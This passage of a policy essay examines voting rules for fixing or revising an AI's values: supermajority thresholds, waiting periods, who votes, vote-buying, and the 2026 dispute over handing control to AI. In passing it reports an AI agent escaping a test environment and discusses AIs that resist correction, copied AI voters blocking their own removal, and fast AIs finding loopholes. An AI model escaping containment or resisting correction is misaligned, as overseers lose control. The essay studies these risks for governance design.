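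Such a procedure would itself need protection. *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* argues that fixing an AI's values requires people to answer every moral question correctly beforehand. If the AI instead accepts correction, people can keep thinking about those questions, but whoever controls it first could use it to seize power. The essay recommends pausing development because it identifies no solution that avoids both dangers. A voting rule can help with the second danger only if no single person can change or ignore it, so people who want an AI's values to stay revisable have a reason to entrench the procedure for revising them.

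### Developers' choices as the status quo

A supermajority rule protects the status quo, which for AI is usually a text written by a company. Under a two-thirds rule, if 60% of voters wanted to change one of Claude's principles, Anthropic's wording would stay even though no electorate had approved it.

*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* points out that Anthropic's text does not name anyone who must approve changes. It would prefer Anthropic to consult a named employee and the latest Claude model on every change, and to announce publicly when it overrules either. It does not call for a supermajority rule like the one that requires three quarters of the American states to ratify a constitutional amendment. The proposal would make changes more visible without giving anyone a veto, which suits a text that Anthropic expects to contain mistakes.

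The objection defeats a general supermajority rule, but not one that covers only permanent choices. If a vote to make certain values permanent fails, the developer's values remain in force, but people could still change them later by simple majority. The public currently has no procedure for doing so, so a group should create one first. Otherwise, every failed vote on a permanent choice would leave the developer free to decide alone.

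### Waiting while others continue

A developer that waits for a vote may fall behind one that does not. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, and said the pause had "a real competitive cost".

Shorter or narrower delays have less effect. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimated the effects of the measures that Amodei announced in November. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the median estimate is that Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model, during which its other research continues, will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

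Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to improve later ones. Lifland gives these median estimates for that proposal and for Anthropic's own 14-day version, if companies applied them throughout the period of rapid progress:

| Wait after each new model | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
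|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. They estimated that the 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

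All of these figures are uncertain, but they weaken the objection when the wait is short, since a company that loses a few days or weeks is unlikely to lose its position. However, four months is much shorter than the gap between elections in most countries, so such a wait could not support anything like double passage.

Competition can also change the best threshold. Suppose that, in Moldovanu and Rosar's example with a discount factor of 0.999, a rival may make its own values permanent before the group votes again. If those values are, on average, as good as the ones the group would make permanent, the best threshold falls as follows.

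| Chance per period that a rival decides first | Best threshold |
|---|---|
| 0% | 97% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 76% |
| 50% | 59% |

If the rival's values are worse, the threshold falls much further. With a 10% chance, a difference of 0.002 per period lowers it from 76% to 36%, because small differences add up over a very long future. A long future is therefore a reason both to wait and to act before somebody with worse values does.

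This reasoning would be dangerous if developers followed it. Any developer that thought its rivals' values were slightly worse than its own would have a reason to make its own values permanent first, and the others would expect this and hurry too. A similar self-confirming expectation led Moldovanu and Rosar's voters to vote to leave. An agreement that binds every developer reduces the danger by making it less likely that any of them decides first.

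People disagree about whether such an agreement can be reached. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, but he wants companies to slow down. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

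A developer can keep training and selling better models under its existing principles while proposed changes to those principles go through a notice period. Public notice for ordinary revisions should therefore do a developer little harm, except when the existing text turns out to be dangerous and needs urgent correction. The risk that competitors will overtake a developer is a serious objection only to rules that stop it from building or using a system.

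### Who would vote

Every voting threshold is a share of some electorate, but nobody has settled who should vote on an AI's values. The electorate could be the company's users, the citizens of one country or everyone alive. The choice matters because the people who build AI may think differently from everyone else. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate that 30–40% of people who work on AI safety support eventually handing control to AI, and describes the idea as extremely unpopular with the public.

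Future people are harder to include. If a choice lasts for a million years, nearly everyone it affects has yet to be born. Nobody can ask them what they want, and a permanent choice would shape their beliefs, so their later approval would be weak evidence that it was right. A representative could speak for them but would have to guess their wishes, whereas keeping values revisable lets them decide for themselves. This supports a high threshold for permanent choices more strongly than it supports any particular way of giving future people votes.

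AI systems raise a different problem if they ever get votes, because their owners can copy them. Suppose 40 of 100 voters support a proposal, and a developer adds copies of an AI system that supports it too.

| Rule | Copies needed to pass the proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 21 | 61 of 121 |
| Two thirds | 80 | 120 of 180 |
| 90% | 500 | 540 of 600 |

If AI systems can vote and are easy to copy, even a 90% rule gives little protection, because someone could make enough copies to reach the threshold. The attacker who took over Beanstalk similarly used borrowed money to get enough votes. A group could fix the list of voters before anyone makes a proposal, or give all copies of a system one shared vote. With the second method, someone must decide when two versions differ enough to count separately, and developers could make slightly different versions to gain votes.

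A cautious group could begin with only human voters and leave open whether to admit AI systems later. Excluding them might be unjust if they have interests that deserve a vote. But people could later correct that exclusion, whereas AI voters with a majority could block their own removal.

One comment on *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* argues that once developers can give an AI any values they like, the remaining problem is ordinary politics, since everyone will want to be present when the system is switched on. A reply argues that power-hungry people would probably win such a struggle. A voting rule can't help prevent that unless the people who control the computers have already agreed to obey it or someone else can make them.

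### Bought votes and threats

Supermajority rules make votes against a change more valuable. Suppose 80 of 100 council members support making a principle permanent. An opponent would have to buy 30 votes to block it under simple majority, but only 6 under a three-quarters rule. A company that profits from the current text could find 6 votes much easier to buy.

The same rule makes a permanent change harder to buy. If only 40 members support it, a buyer needs 11 more votes under simple majority and 35 under three quarters. Bribing members to pass a permanent change can also do more harm than bribing them to block it, because the change may do damage that no later council can repair. If the change is blocked, people can still revise the existing values, and the council can vote again after discovering the bribes.

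The force of a threat depends on what happens when a vote fails. A developer might warn that it will make its own values permanent unless the council accepts its terms. In the bargaining model that troubled Yudkowsky, a 1% minority had power because failure to agree led to a random choice. A group can avoid this by adopting revisable values whenever a vote fails, and by requiring less than unanimity. Secret ballots also help, because someone buying votes cannot check how members voted. None of these measures works against a developer that can carry out its threat without the council's permission.

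### What a wait in days means

Waiting-period rules assume that everyone involved thinks at about the same speed. Finnveden and colleagues note that computer hardware can send signals far faster than human nerve cells. If an AI system reasoned 50 times as fast as a person, a 14-day wait would give it the equivalent of 700 days of thinking, while the voters would still have 14. Reviewers could use that time to check a proposal thoroughly, but someone with bad intentions could use it to look for loopholes.

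AI could also speed up events. If technology and politics changed several times as fast as they do now, the facts could change so much between two votes held two years apart that the votes would effectively be about different questions. Yet two years might still be too little time for people to think the choice through.

A rule could deal with part of this by combining a minimum waiting period with required events. For example, final approval might have to wait at least a year and until an outside body had tested the system and published its findings. The waiting period would give people time to argue and change their minds, and the test would provide the information. If the proposal changed significantly because of the findings, the waiting period would start again.

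A waiting period, however long, does not help if voters cannot judge what they are voting on. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume rulers and ruled think at roughly comparable levels. He tests a hypothetical superintelligent authority against six requirements, including accountability and the ability to correct it, and finds structural failures in four. Better institutions could probably repair two of these failures. The other two are that citizens could not follow the authority's reasons and would stay under its power even if it treated them well. Rost thinks these need new theory.

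He also finds that separate safeguards begin to fail at the same time. Suppose a legislature, a court and a referendum would each miss a harmful proposal 20% of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would miss it in 0.8% of cases. If all three relied on the same AI for advice and shared its blind spots, the figure could reach 20%. Adding a third vote or a longer wait would then make little difference.

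This is a reason to avoid final decisions that voters cannot assess, even when a large majority supports them. When a decision can be revised, people can sometimes judge it by its results without understanding the reasoning, as patients do with doctors. To do this, they need results they can measure themselves and the power to stop.

### The dispute of November 2026

Leading AI companies have begun to argue about whether people should hand decisions over to superintelligent AI, a choice that might be final. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, do so once it was safe. People who hold this view argue that, similarly, once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less.

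Mills also quoted Amodei as saying in February that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Amodei has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI work at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the idea of a gradual handover "terrible", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

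Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its original article.

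Observers disagree about how credible the denial is. Williams argues that one can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from clearer statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. But he thinks most AI companies reject a handover without having a better plan, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.

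The comparison with cars leaves out irreversibility. A city can withdraw driverless cars if accidents increase, so a good safety record is enough reason for a simple majority to allow them. A country that gives an AI control of its army and courts may be unable to take that control back, so voters would also need to know how the AI will behave later, in untested conditions. Rost adds, following the philosopher David Estlund, that knowing more than other people does not by itself give anyone a right to rule them.

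Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful because people can usually take back a single task. The distinction is harder to apply when AI completes thousands of tasks that a government depends on. Each task may be easy to take back, but eventually there may be no officials who know how to do the work.

Some people in the industry expect a handover whether or not anyone chooses it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes Ball as saying that colleagues agree because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. In Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026), an employee of a large AI company says he would not prefer permanent human disempowerment but can see no other outcome once superintelligence exists. This belief can help bring about a handover, because people who think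 it is certain have little reason to resist it or design a vote on it.

OpenAI's leaders proposed a partial alternative on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. AI companies would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Stopping would be the default, and the burden of proof would fall on the developer, much as a supermajority rule puts it on supporters of change. However, Constantin points out that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without an agreed judge, each company could decide for itself that its safeguards were enough.

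Amodei appeals to democratic processes, and OpenAI holds that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but neither specifies a voting rule. A simple majority in one legislature, a worldwide referendum and a double majority of people and countries are all democratic but could give different answers.

### An illustrative design

The objections to thresholds are more serious for ordinary revisions than for permanent choices, so a group could use a separate procedure for each. Suppose an assembly of 1,000 people, chosen by lot, decides the values of a widely used AI system. Before each vote, an independent panel classifies the proposed value as revisable or final. A value is revisable if a later assembly could restore the old one within a year without anyone else's consent, including the AI's, and final otherwise.

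| | Revisable value | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice | 30 days | One year |
| Number of votes | One | Two, held two years apart |
| Adopted if | More members vote yes than no | At least 75% vote yes both times |
| Closed to new votes for 20 years if | Never | At least 75% vote no both times |
| Any other result | The present value stays | Present values stay revisable, and the question stays open |
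| Expiry | None | After 20 years the value becomes revisable again |

The 75% threshold is a convention, though it matches the formula for unequal stakes if each loser loses three times as much as each gainer gains. The rule for final values is two-sided, like the one Moldovanu and Rosar considered, but rejecting a proposal closes the question for only 20 years, in case a good option comes up again.

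An AI built to resist changes to a value would also resist a later vote to change it, so the expiry date has to be part of the value. The assembly must have developers train the AI to protect the value for 20 years and then accept new instructions. Finnveden and colleagues' argument allows for values that specify when the AI should stop pursuing them. The panel still treats the choice as final, because nobody can be sure that the AI will accept new instructions when the 20 years end.

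**A revisable decision.** The assembly considers whether the AI should give its own opinion when users ask about disputed political questions. After 30 days' notice, it votes 540 to 460 in favor, and the developer makes the change. A year later, researchers find that many users simply adopt the AI's opinions, and the assembly votes 580 to 420 to reverse the mistake. A 75% rule would have blocked the original change. But if the developer had introduced the policy at the start, the same rule would have blocked the 580 to 420 vote to remove it.

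**A final decision.** The assembly has already banned the AI from helping anyone make certain dangerous viruses, using the rule for revisable values. It now considers making the AI resist any change to that ban. In the first vote, 780 of the 1,000 members support this. Over the next two years, scientists discover that the ban's wording would also stop the AI from helping to develop some vaccines. In the second vote, only 690 members support the proposal, below the 75% required. The existing ban remains in force, and the assembly corrects the wording by simple majority. If one vote had been enough, the AI would have resisted that correction for 20 years.

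The design fails if values become permanent gradually. Finnveden and colleagues expect that an institution could increase its stability over decades, so there might be no single moment when it locked in its values. Suppose ten revisable changes each reduce the chance that people could take back control by a tenth. After ten changes, the chance is about 35% of what it was (0.9¹⁰), but the panel has never seen a proposal that looked final. The panel could assess the combined effect of past changes every year and ask the developer to prove it can still restore an older version of the AI. A successful test would show only that the AI accepts correction now.

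That weakness also affects how the panel classifies proposals. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when people correct it or shut it down. Rost describes it as an open question whether anyone can ensure this in a system capable enough to resist. The panel might therefore classify a value as revisable and discover its mistake only when the assembly tried to change that value.

Two votes may also give less protection than they appear to. In the example, independent scientists found the problem with the vaccines. If the members and the scientists had all relied on the same AI, and it had missed the problem, the second vote would probably have had the same result as the first.

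The two-year gap can also be harmful. If a rival is about to release a system with worse permanent values, the assembly may lose its chance to act first. The assembly can adopt a revisable ban within 30 days, but the ban binds only developers that accept the assembly's authority. An emergency exception would let it act permanently at once, but would also give supporters of every final proposal a reason to declare an emergency.
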